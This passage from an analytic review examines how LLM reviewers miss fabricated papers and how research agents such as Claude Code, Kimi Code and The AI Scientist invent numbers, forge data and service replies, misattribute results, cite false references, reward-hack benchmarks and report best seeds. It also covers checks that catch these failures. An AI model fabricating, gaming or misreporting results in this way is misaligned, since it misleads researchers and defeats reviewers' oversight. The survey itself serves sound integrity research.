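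The simulation could not reveal this problem because it gave each paper a known quality and added only independent errors. The experiment itself probably had a shared error, because all three models came from one company, used the same rubric and were given the same invented tables. Reviewers from several companies might share fewer weaknesses, but they would still have no way to check the tables.

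### Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication

The study tested two defences. In review-with-detection, the model writes a normal review and also labels the paper as supported or at risk of fabrication, quoting passages as evidence. In detection-only, the model gives just the label and the evidence. The test set had 50 real ICLR 2025 submissions and 50 fabricated papers.

Adding the integrity check increased the share of papers for which at least one reviewer model reported a concern from 57.3% to 86.0%. It also increased the acceptance rate, from 28.0% to 44.0% at the threshold of 7 and from 37.0% to 58.0% at 6.667.

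The results don't establish that the check helped fabricated papers get accepted. The acceptance rates appear to cover the whole mixed set, since 37.0% of 50 is not a whole number of papers. The table does not separate real papers from fabricated ones, so the 16 additional acceptances at the threshold of 7 could be of either kind. At least eight fabricated papers were accepted with the check in place, because the panel accepted 58 papers at the lower threshold and only 50 in the set were real. At least 36 of the 86 papers that drew a concern were real, because only 50 were fabricated.

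The panel's acceptance rate before the check, 28 papers out of 100, also looks low. In the main experiment, the average acceptance rate for fabricated papers was 47% at the threshold of 7, and ICLR's rate for real papers is 32%. At those rates, a set of 50 fabricated and 50 real papers would get about 40 acceptances, if the fabricated papers came evenly from the six set-ups. The unusually low starting point may account for part of the rise. The experiment does show that asking reviewers to check integrity did not make their scores stricter overall.

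As detectors, the models did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time:

| Model and defence | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review-with-detection | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3, detection-only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57% |
| o4-mini, review-with-detection | 0.0% | 8.0% | 46% |
| o4-mini, detection-only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, review-with-detection | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50% |
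| GPT-4.1, detection-only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 56% |

Only o3 with review-with-detection was clearly better than chance. Under both defences, o4-mini flagged real papers more often than fabricated ones.

In *BadScientist*, the models look for fabricated or unsupported content, but the project page describes the task as detecting AI-generated content. A model could detect AI-generated content by recognising machine-written prose, without judging the evidence. Every fabricated paper in the test was machine-written, so the results don't show which skill a model used.

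### What a flag is worth when fabrication is rare

Half the papers in the test set were fabricated, a much larger share than a venue would expect. Suppose that 5% of submissions are fabricated and that a venue uses the best detector, o3 with review-with-detection. Of 1,000 submissions, 50 are fabricated and the detector flags about 41 of them. It also flags about 427 of the 950 honest papers. The probability that a flagged paper is fabricated is

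(0.05 × 0.816) / (0.05 × 0.816 + 0.95 × 0.449) ≈ 0.09

About nine in ten of the detector's flags at the venue would fall on honest papers, compared with about 35% in the test set. The detector is equally good in both cases, but the venue has 19 honest papers for each fabricated one.

The assumed rate of 5% may be a little high for papers submitted by people. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), which simulates a conference whose members sometimes cheat, has a rate of 3.3%, in line with survey estimates of misconduct. At that rate, only about 6% of the flags would be correct. The rate could be much higher among papers from research agents, in which case each flag would be more likely to be correct.

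Choosing a more cautious model does not solve the problem. In the detection-only setting, GPT-4.1 flags 12% of honest papers, but it also misses about three-quarters of the fabricated ones. If 5% of papers are fabricated, about 10% of its flags are correct. At the same rate of fabrication, half of o3's flags would be correct if it cut the share of honest papers it flags from 45% to about 4% while still detecting as many fabricated ones.

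The detector would still have some use for sorting submissions. About nine of the roughly 533 submissions it did not flag, or 1.7%, would be fabricated. A venue that examined only the flagged papers could find most of the fabrications while checking just under half of the submissions. At a conference the size of NeurIPS, that would still mean checking about 10,000 papers.

The Agents4Science audit of BadScientist included a false alarm. Claude Code listed "non-existent model names" among its critical red flags, referring to GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. OpenAI had released all four by August 2025, two months before the audit, but Claude Code's information was out of date.

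Jiang and colleagues recommend that venues treat automated flags as a reason for further checks and never as accusations, and that authors be presumed innocent and able to appeal. They warn that false flags may affect people whose writing departs from mainstream academic prose more than others, such as non-native English speakers. They also recommend that venues disclose their use of AI, log the models' inputs and outputs, have people examine all flagged papers, and accept a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag. At o3's error rates, that last rule would send almost half of honest papers to a senior reviewer.

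### Missing comparisons

The study has no control group of honest papers by the same research agent. Its acceptance rates therefore combine the effects of the invented results, the presentation and machine-written prose in general. *LLM-REVal* found that language-model reviewers gave machine-written papers higher scores than human-written ones, and a manual check of the largest gaps ruled out higher quality as the explanation. Some of the 67% may reflect this preference.

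A control group could come from an agent that wrote about the same 25 topics in the same style but ran the experiments and reported whatever it found. If the panel accepted 60% of those papers, invented results would add little to the score, and the main problem would be a bias toward machine-written papers. If it accepted 20%, the invented results would explain most of the fabricated papers' success. The panel's acceptance of papers with no evidence behind them already shows gaming, but the control is needed to find the cause and choose a remedy.

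Human reviewers did not score the BadScientist papers, but they might also have accepted many of them. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which describes a method for detecting fabricated papers from their tables, paired real papers with ones invented by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Participants in its human study found them hard to tell apart. *LLM-REVal* argues that fabrication is inherently hard to establish during review unless the paper contradicts itself or gets a fact wrong. The weakness that BadScientist exposes may therefore come partly from reviewing only the manuscript, whether the reviewer is a human or an LLM.

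Older forensic tools look for contradictions in a paper's reported numbers. Some test whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If twenty people answer a question with whole numbers, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported 3.48 is an error or an invention. Another tool, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. These checks catch careless fabrication, but *TAB-AUDIT* points out that they were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model. A model that invents all of a paper's results can make the numbers consistent with one another.

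The reviewers were also models from 2025, and at least one of them judged ordinary papers poorly. In *All Accept, No Reject*, Verma and Landrum (2026) had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from an open dataset. GPT-5 and o3 came close to the human acceptance rate of about 67%, while the other four, including GPT-4.1, accepted more than 98%. Jiang and colleagues' thresholds correct for leniency, but not for a failure to tell good papers from bad.

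### What newer models find

The closest evidence on newer reviewers comes from errors planted in real papers, which are easier to detect than a wholly invented study. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% in the machine-learning papers. Most reviewer systems had false-positive rates below 10% on copies without the planted errors. These rates are not directly comparable with o3's 45%, because they count mistaken criticisms of particular points rather than false suspicions that a whole paper was invented.

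A planted error usually conflicts with something else, such as another number in the paper or the source it cites, but an invented paper may contain no such conflict. The planted errors most like fabrication are false statements about cited work, because the manuscript alone may give no sign of them. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 caught only about a fifth of these, while Skepthical, a reviewer system that the team built to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 47%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better. Outside information thus helped when the reviewer did not already have it. To detect that an experiment was never run, a reviewer would need logs and data, which background knowledge cannot replace.

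Newer models can also be much stricter than the 2025 panel without being more discerning. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four current models review 200 articles published in 2026 by journals including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. They recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the reviews, with individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. When Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each manuscript, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. A model that rejects nearly everything would also reject nearly every fabricated paper, so it would look like an excellent defence in an experiment that included no real papers. A repeat of BadScientist with current models would therefore have to report how many real papers they accept at the same threshold.

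Newer models also differ in how readily they write such papers. Gibney (2026), in *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, reports a test of how often models produced material that someone could use for academic fraud. Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 1% of the time and Grok-3 more than 30%. Research agents built on language models may refuse less often. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave such agents pseudoscientific projects, including inventing a perpetual motion machine. All the agents tested completed full projects within minutes and seldom refused. Refusals can prevent only fabrication that someone requests, and research agents that run real experiments also report false numbers without being told to.

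## False numbers and references from agents that do run experiments

Research agents have reported false results since outsiders began testing them. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) carried out the first thorough independent test of The AI Scientist in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked an early version, running on GPT-4o, to find ways to reduce the energy use of recommendation algorithms. Five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and several manuscripts contained made-up numbers. One experiment improved accuracy but used more computing power, the opposite of its goal. The papers cited a median of five sources, and some still contained placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here". A careful reader could catch many of these problems from the manuscript alone. Later agents write cleaner papers, and finding their false numbers usually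 requires checking the files behind the paper.

### ResearchArena

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested three newer agents: Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, and Moonshot's Kimi Code running K2.5. In its test environment, ResearchArena, a general-purpose coding agent receives a topic and short written guidelines, then comes up with the idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each.

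The guidelines required these agents to match every number exactly to their experiment results, cite only publications they had verified, and report negative results honestly. An agent that could not run a planned experiment was allowed to leave a note explaining why and move on.

Every paper then went through three kinds of review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer read only the manuscript. In artifact-aware review, the three agents reviewed all the papers, including their own, with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two members of the team checked each paper by hand against its artifacts. They concentrated on integrity because they could check numbers directly against the results file, whereas novelty is a matter of judgement.

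For comparison, the team also ran the Stanford tool on 200 human papers from ICLR 2025 and on 102 papers by FARS:

| Papers | Mean manuscript-only score | Reviews that recommended acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted by ICLR | 5.59 | 76% |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 41% |
| Human, weighted average | 5.42 | 60% |
| Human, rejected by ICLR | 5.34 | 52% |
| FARS | 5.06 | 22% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 13% |
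| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 5% |

The weighted average counts accepted and rejected papers in the same proportions as the conference, about 32 to 68. By this measure, Claude Code matched the typical ICLR submission and scored higher than FARS, which reportedly cost about $1,040 a paper.

The score hardly separates good human papers from bad ones, however. Accepted papers averaged only 0.25 points more than rejected ones, while human reviewers, whose scores fed into the decisions, put 1.52 points between the same two groups. The gap of 0.25 points is also small next to the spread within each group, where the standard deviations are 0.59 and 0.75. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the tool ranks a random accepted paper above a random rejected one with probability

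Φ(0.25 / √(0.59² + 0.75²)) ≈ 0.60

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Jiang and Ng reported about 75% for the same tool. A mean of 5.45 therefore says little about whether Claude Code's papers resemble accepted or rejected work.

The tool's written reviews were less favourable to generated papers than its scores were. The tool doesn't make accept or reject decisions, so the team read each review and judged whether it amounted to a recommendation to accept. Claude Code's papers had a higher average score than the rejected human papers, but fewer of their reviews favoured acceptance, which anyone who looked only at the scores would have missed.

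### Scores and findings with the files open

Scores fell when reviewers could see the artifacts. Claude Code's average dropped from 5.45 to 4.60, Codex's from 4.93 to 4.51 and Kimi Code's from 4.24 to 3.38. Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 to 0.09. The acceptance threshold was 8, and no paper averaged more than 6. Reviewers who saw the artifacts and those who didn't disagreed most about a Kimi Code paper on privacy in compressed models. Its manuscript-only score of 5.3 was the highest of any Kimi Code paper and about the average for rejected human papers. All three artifact-aware reviewers gave it 0, which the guidelines reserve for trivial, wrong or fabricated work.

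These drops don't isolate the effect of the artifacts, because the reviewers, the rubric and the scale changed too. The reviewing agents also differed greatly in severity, with average scores of 2.9 from Codex, 4.0 from Claude Code and 5.7 from Kimi Code. Even with access to the files, Kimi Code scored each agent's papers higher on average than the Stanford tool had. A clean test would have the same reviewer score the same papers with and without artifacts, and would include human-written papers with their code.

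Comparisons between groups of papers are safer, since the same panel reviewed them all. The manuscript-only reviewer scored Codex and Kimi Code higher on topics that need graphics processors (GPUs), such as computer vision, than on topics that run on ordinary processors. When the artifacts were visible, this gap disappeared for Codex and reversed for Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write better-looking papers in these well-established fields, but that GPU experiments are harder to run correctly.

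The hand check found large differences in honesty between the agents:

| Agent | Papers that contradict their artifacts | Papers with false references | Average time per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 6.8 hours |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 13.0 hours |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 4.1 hours |

Each agent wrote 39 papers, so Codex's 5% is two papers. A paper counts the same whether one number is wrong or all of them are. Codex's rate was low partly because its experiments were modest. The team judged that 41% of Codex's papers had too little evidence, and Codex described many of its papers as pilot studies. Kimi Code planned more experiments per paper than the other agents and spent the least time running them.

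Reviewers with access to artifacts did not always act on a discrepancy. A Claude Code paper on compilers claims results on 87 test programs, but its files support only 20. The artifact-aware reviewers still gave it an average of 5.33, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher. The guidelines called for automatic rejection of any paper whose numbers did not match its results. Since the three reviewers used even-numbered scores, at least one must have given it a 6 or more, which was not a rejection.

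### Newer agents

Lee, Kim and colleagues (October 2026) tested nine newer agents in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished ideas for follow-ups to their own papers and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The agents produced 135 submissions. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

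The check is strict, since one failed item fails the whole submission, and the judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the agent with the best record. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined both issues in *Beyond fabrication*, a re-analysis of the same submissions. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rejudge 30 of them, and it passed 12, while the official judge had passed six. The pass rate therefore depends heavily on the judge, though both judges found OpenAI's agents the cleanest.

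Alfaqeeh and colleagues also counted failures by item and found that 469 of 2,376 integrity items failed, or about 20%. The failure rate was 52% for items comparing the paper with the code, 38% for items tracing numbers to their source, and only 1% for items checking for hard-coded results. In one typical case, the paper claimed 400 rounds of training but the logs showed 320. In another, the paper claimed ten seeds but the agent had run nine. These papers describe roughly what the agent did, but they would still mislead a reader about the evidence.

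Across these studies, the false reports fall into five kinds, and each leaves different traces:

| Kind | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invented number | A Kimi Code paper's program draws its "measurements" at random around averages written into the code | Code that produces the results |
| Setting never implemented | A paper describes a model term that its final simulation never applies | Code and configuration files |
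| Baseline never run | A Kimi Code paper reports a rival method's results without running it | Missing runs and logs |
| False reference | A citation names a work that does not exist | Bibliographic databases |
| Real number, wrong claim | A paper reports a baseline's result as its own method's | Labels in the results files |

### Tracing numbers to their source

Misattributed numbers are easy to miss because a search of the agent's files will find them. In one submission, the paper gave its proposed method a fidelity of 0.9992, a value that the files record for the baseline. Another paper reported 0.045 as an error when the matching entry was the standard deviation of a different run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tries to establish which result a number belongs to. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model:

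1. It collects the paper's decimals, percentages and numbers in scientific notation that have at least two significant digits, along with the words around them. For a number in a table, those words come from the row label, column header and caption.
2. It collects the numbers in the machine-written results files, along with the words that label them there. It ignores code and prose, because a number written there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
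3. It matches each reported number with every stored value that rounds to it.
4. It scores each match by how far the two sets of words overlap.
5. It repeats the process for ten decoys, which are numbers slightly above or below the reported one. It certifies the reported number only if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set that labels the stored value, the score is

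s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

For example, if the claim has nine words, the label has six and they share four, the score is 4 / (√11 · √9) ≈ 0.40. One paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was a stored value of 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 stored values. The best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

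The team then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The other 211 included 158 that came from the result the paper described, 47 that matched only a different result, and six that matched nothing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most unsupported numbers in this benchmark are misattributed, since 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers appear somewhere in the files. After correcting for how they sampled the numbers, they put the misattributed share at 81%.

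The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the files contain so many numbers that about 87% of decoys, which are wrong by construction, match something. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, around 46 might still have matched a stored value by chance. Such coincidences can be labeled "misattributed". One overhead factor of 1.57 got that label, although it matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Cases like the 0.9992 are better evidence because the matching value belongs to a closely related result. They show that misattribution happens, but not how much of the problem it accounts for.

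The hand labels also allow a comparison between the checker and a language-model verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the text around each number and the three best matches:

| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
| Language-model verifier | 95% | 36% |
| Strict checker | 49% | 13% |

The language-model verifier accepts nearly all the supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The strict checker accepts far fewer unsupported numbers, but it fails to certify half of the supported ones in the labelled sample. That sample contained extra certified numbers, so the miss rate across whole papers is higher, at about two-thirds. The checker tends to miss numbers in sentences that report several results and numbers from dense grids of similar results, where the decoys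 match equally well. A number it does not certify is therefore not necessarily false. Combining the two methods works better. Among numbers that the team had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were supported.

The official judge may also check too few numbers, since it had only two or three items per submission on tracing them. Claude Opus 5.5's submissions failed only 14% of these items, but the checker certified just 14% of their numbers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reports its headline results correctly and is less careful with the rest, which a reviewer who checks only the headline results would not notice. They recommend that agents insert numbers into the paper directly from the results files instead of retyping them, which would prevent most of these errors.

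### False references

A reviewer can look up references without seeing any artifacts, but must decide what counts as false. ResearchArena's rates include nonexistent works, made-up authors and wrong bibliographic details, so some of Kimi Code's 72% may be ordinary errors. In the study of citations and reward hacking, Naboulsi used a narrower definition. A real work cited with the wrong year still counted as real, but a real title paired with another work's authors counted as fabricated because no such work exists.

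Naboulsi pre-registered that study, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before querying any model. Requests for citations increased fabrication, and longer answers explain only part of the increase. The post-trained models fabricated citations in about 74% of answers when the prompt asked for at least two citations, and in about 45% when it asked only for a similarly long answer.

Other results make reward hacking a less convincing explanation. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions whose real sources are obscure, where the incentive to invent one is strongest, but it did not. Most of the rise also appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no reward. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of the base models after this stage, and about 17 times after the later stages.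 This timing fits imitation of well-referenced answers at least as well as it fits reward hacking.

A simple evaluator that Naboulsi trained on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, preferred the post-trained model's answer in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference almost disappeared. But the experiments used short answers from open-weight models, and research agents that can search the literature may behave differently.

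Automated checks of references make mistakes too. On a sample of 50 citations, database searches alone agreed with Naboulsi's labels 46% of the time. Adding a language model with web search raised agreement to 96%, but the combined system was right about 72% of the time on a second sample with more fabrications. It also labeled some real works as fabricated.

### Filling a gap instead of stopping

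Agents may invent results because they carry on when they should stop. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) tested this in *SciIntegrity-Bench* with 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly, such as analyzing a data file that contains only column headings. The right response is to say that the task is impossible. Seven models attempted every task, for a total of 231 runs. Human annotators found misconduct in 36 runs (16%) and some problem with the work in 34%.

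The team looked more closely at three tasks with missing data, running each model three times with the original instructions and three times with milder ones. The original instructions forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Removing that pressure made the agents more open about what they had done, but hardly changed how often they made up data:

| | Runs with made-up data | Runs that did not disclose it |
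|---|---|---|
| Instructions that forbid stopping | 36 of 63 (57%) | 13 of 63 (21%) |
| Those instructions removed | 35 of 63 (56%) | 2 of 63 (3%) |

The abstract says that all seven models generated synthetic data in the missing-data tasks, but the counts show that this happened in just over half of the runs. The samples are small, and the authors labelled the runs themselves without measuring how well their labels agreed. Still, the result fits ResearchArena, where some agents invented results for an experiment they had permission to skip.

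Some agents produced false records alongside false data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows from an empty file, then described four machines that the file never mentioned and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. The script that generated the data looked like an ordinary preprocessing step. A Qwen model that lacked the access key for an online service wrote a fake reply from the service, complete with a message number and usage figures, and analysed the fake reply. Yang and colleagues also tried to automate the labelling in SciIntegrity-Bench, but language models with a task-specific checklist stayed below 85% accuracy, even when they could see the full record of a run.

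### How an artifact-aware reviewer checks one number

Suppose a paper claims that its method reaches 84.7% accuracy on a test set, averaged over five seeds. ResearchArena's guidelines tell reviewers to compare the paper's numbers with the results files, read the logs and confirm that the code implements the method. For this number, a full check would go as follows:

1. Pin down the claim: which method, which test set, which measure and what kind of average.
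2. Find the stored result with those labels. If 84.7 appears only under the baseline's name, the paper has misattributed it. If it appears nowhere, the agent may have invented it or failed to save it.
3. Recalculate the average from the five stored values.
4. Open the logs. They should show five training runs with different seeds, each ending at the stored value.
5. Compare the configuration files with the settings in the paper, and read the code to confirm that it implements the method and calculates accuracy from the model's predictions.
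6. If the computing budget allows, run the code again from a clean copy.

The early steps take little effort but are easy to pass. The Kimi Code paper whose measurements were sampled around prewritten averages could pass the second and third steps, because its results files could match the paper perfectly and only the code shows that no model produced the numbers.

A reviewer can seldom do all this for every number. The 99 submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran through their checker contain an average of 147 numbers each. An automatic checker can clear some of the numbers and leave the rest to a language model or a person, who should check more than the headline results.

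### Forged and missing artifacts

An artifact-aware reviewer compares the agent's outputs with each other, so it will find no mismatch if the agent forged the data and logs to match the paper. Rerunning the code exposes a log that the code could not have produced, but a script that generates fake data from a fixed seed will reproduce the same false result each time. To catch that, the reviewer has to compare the data with their original source. Logs that the computing platform writes and the agent cannot edit would also be harder to forge.

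When artifacts are missing, a reviewer cannot tell whether the experiment never happened or the agent did not keep the files. Of the six numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not find in the files, some came from earlier publications and others looked like calculations that the agent had made while writing and never saved. Under ResearchArena's guidelines, reviewers should give a paper without source code no more than 4. This removes the advantage of withholding files, but it also penalises honest authors who cannot share them. Even complete and genuine artifacts show only that the number came from the experiment, which may itself be invalid.

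## Experiments that reach a real number by a shortcut

A paper can match its experiment logs exactly and still be wrong if test data leaked into training, or if the agent chose an easy benchmark, used an unsuitable metric, or reported only its best run. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist, for these four failures. Agent Laboratory carries out research ideas that a person supplies, and version 2 of The AI Scientist starts without human-written code.

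### How two research agents arrived at flattering numbers

A public benchmark may be in a language model's training data, so Luo and colleagues invented a new task. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape", determines whether the correct label is accept or reject.

The team tested benchmark selection by offering the agents 20 datasets with meaningless names and asking them to pick four. The list gave the best previous accuracy on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. The AI Scientist took 47.1% of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the team removed the previous results, that share fell to 18.0%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice.

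The leakage test used deliberately wrong labels. If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, a model that has learned the rule perfectly will agree with only 80% of them, so a much higher accuracy suggests the model saw the test labels. Neither agent trained on the test data. The AI Scientist still reported accuracies of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it generated itself, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. In a short talk on the study, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said the agents peeked at test data, but the published results do not support that.

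For metrics, the team defined two equally reasonable measures. One gives more weight to examples with many different shapes:

shape-weighted accuracy = Σ *c*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *c*ᵢ

Here *c*ᵢ is the number of different shapes in example *i*, and *a*ᵢ is 1 if the model labels the example correctly and 0 if not. The other measure uses the number of different colours instead. Wrong labels on some of the complex examples made the two measures differ, so an agent could make its method look better by reporting only the higher one. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used substitutes such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found arbitrary choices of measure but no sign of deliberate misuse.

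The clearest result concerns selective reporting. Both agents produce several candidate experiments and use a language model to pick one to develop or report. The team took sets of five candidates and reversed their test results, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. If the selection step ignored test results, its choices would not have changed.

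| Agent and condition | Picked the best candidate by training and validation | Picked the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original results | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, test results reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist, original results | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist, test results reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

A test set gives a fair estimate only if nobody uses it to choose what to report. These agents used it that way in normal operation, so their reported results would tend to be too high even if no test data leaked into training.

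### Shortcuts that agents could have ignored

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) measures how often agents take a shortcut when an honest route is also open. Agents get a training set and a public test set, and must score as high as possible on the public set. The benchmark also scores each solution on a held-out set that the agent never sees. The shortcuts work only on the public set, so a large gap between the two scores exposes them.

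In the first of three tasks, many rows of data come from the same source, such as one person or device. The value to predict is

*y* = β·*x* + *b*ₑ + noise

where *x* is the row's features, β is a set of weights that the agent can learn, and *b*ₑ is an offset peculiar to source *e*. The same sources appear in the training and public test sets, so an agent can look up a source's past values instead of predicting from the features. The held-out set has new sources, for which the lookup is useless. In the second task, public test rows have near-copies in the training set. The labels in the third are coin flips, so the honest result is 50% accuracy and a report that there is nothing to learn.

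Each of seven agents had 180 runs. Half of the runs included a validity rule, which warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources. Two language-model judges, which agreed on 93.6% of runs, decided whether the final solution was reward hacking:

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
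| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The overall rate was 57.1%. Kimi's low rate is misleading because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it logged any, the rate was 46.8%. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated sources, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. In the two prediction tasks, the median gap between public and held-out error was 1.005 for solutions judged to be hacking and 0.012 for the others. The judges had seen the held-out scores, so this gap does not independently confirm their verdicts.

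It is debatable whether all of this counts as hacking. Looking up a source's past values is ordinary modelling if future data will come from the same sources, and the basic instructions asked only for the lowest error. The 60.2% is therefore a better measure of how often results failed to generalise than of how often agents cheated. This defence is weaker for the runs with the validity rule, which warned against this kind of overlap. The rate in those runs was still 54.0%. A paper that presents the public score as accuracy on new sources is wrong whatever the motive.

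Other agents have hacked less. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in preliminary experiments rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. The results may differ from BaitBench's because BaitBench's shortcuts look like normal modelling, whereas editing the scoring program does not. A Princeton team's system built on Claude Opus 4.8 ran hundreds of experiments on two research questions without reward hacking, according to the Chinese news report *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (虎嗅网, 2026). Scientists who had written their own papers on those questions still gave the system's papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

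### A gain from the best of 20 seeds

Suppose an agent invents a method that is no better than the existing one. Both average 70.0% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds. The agent trains its method with 20 seeds and reports the best run. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 72.8%. The reviewer sees a gain of 2.8 points and cannot know about the other 19 runs. A twenty-first run would have a 1 in 21 chance of beating the best of the first 20.

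Checking the paper's number against the results file does not expose the shortcut, because the file lists 72.8% under the method's name, from a real run on the right test set. Repeating that run with its saved seed should give 72.8% again. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses re-execution to establish whether a reported result follows from its code, but here the result does follow from the code and the claimed improvement is still false.

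New test data would remove only part of the gain. Some seeds produce a model that really is better, while others produce one that happens to suit this particular test set. If each kind of luck accounts for half the variance, the checks would give these results on average:

| Check | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Repeat the run with the saved seed | 72.8% |
| Test the saved model on new data | 71.4% |
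| Train again with new seeds | 70.0% |
| Average all 20 runs in the full history | 70.0% |

A single new run could also be lucky or unlucky. The average of five has a standard error of 1.5 / √5 ≈ 0.67 points, small enough to show that a gain of 2.8 points is not typical. The existing method's score must also be an average over several runs, since comparing one method's best run with another's average produces an apparent gain even if the methods are equally good. Averaging the old runs takes almost no effort, but it works only if all of them were recorded.

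Many agents run only one seed. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* lists this among the design flaws that research agents overlooked. A single run is not biased upward if nobody selected it from several, but it doesn't show the reviewer how much the result varies.

### Which check exposes which shortcut

Each shortcut can survive a check that exposes another:

| Shortcut | Train again with new seeds | Test on new data | Other evidence |
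|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test data | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Code that splits the data |
| Easy benchmark | Gain remains | Gain remains if the new data are equally easy | Results on the benchmarks left out |
| Unsuitable metric | Gain usually remains | Gain usually remains | The original plan, and the agreed metric recalculated |
| Best run only | Gain disappears | Part of the gain disappears | Full run history |

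Checking reported numbers against logs exposes none of the four shortcuts, however thorough the check. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their output files. Such a ledger helps guard against fabrication, but every entry could be correct for an experiment with leaked data.

New data must also be independent of whatever the shortcut relies on. In BaitBench's first task, only data from new sources would expose the shortcut, because new rows from the old sources would leave it intact. Reruns can also go wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents that lacked the necessary materials sometimes returned the numbers reported in the paper they were meant to reproduce. It also cites an ICML 2026 project whose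 organisers withdrew an accusation of error after finding that the rerun had compared runtimes in different units.

### Finding the shortcut in the agent's record

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect the four failures. For each failure they assembled 200 projects by the two agents, half of them with the failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code. In the study's 2025 version, the accuracies were as follows, where guessing would give 50%:

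| Failure | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
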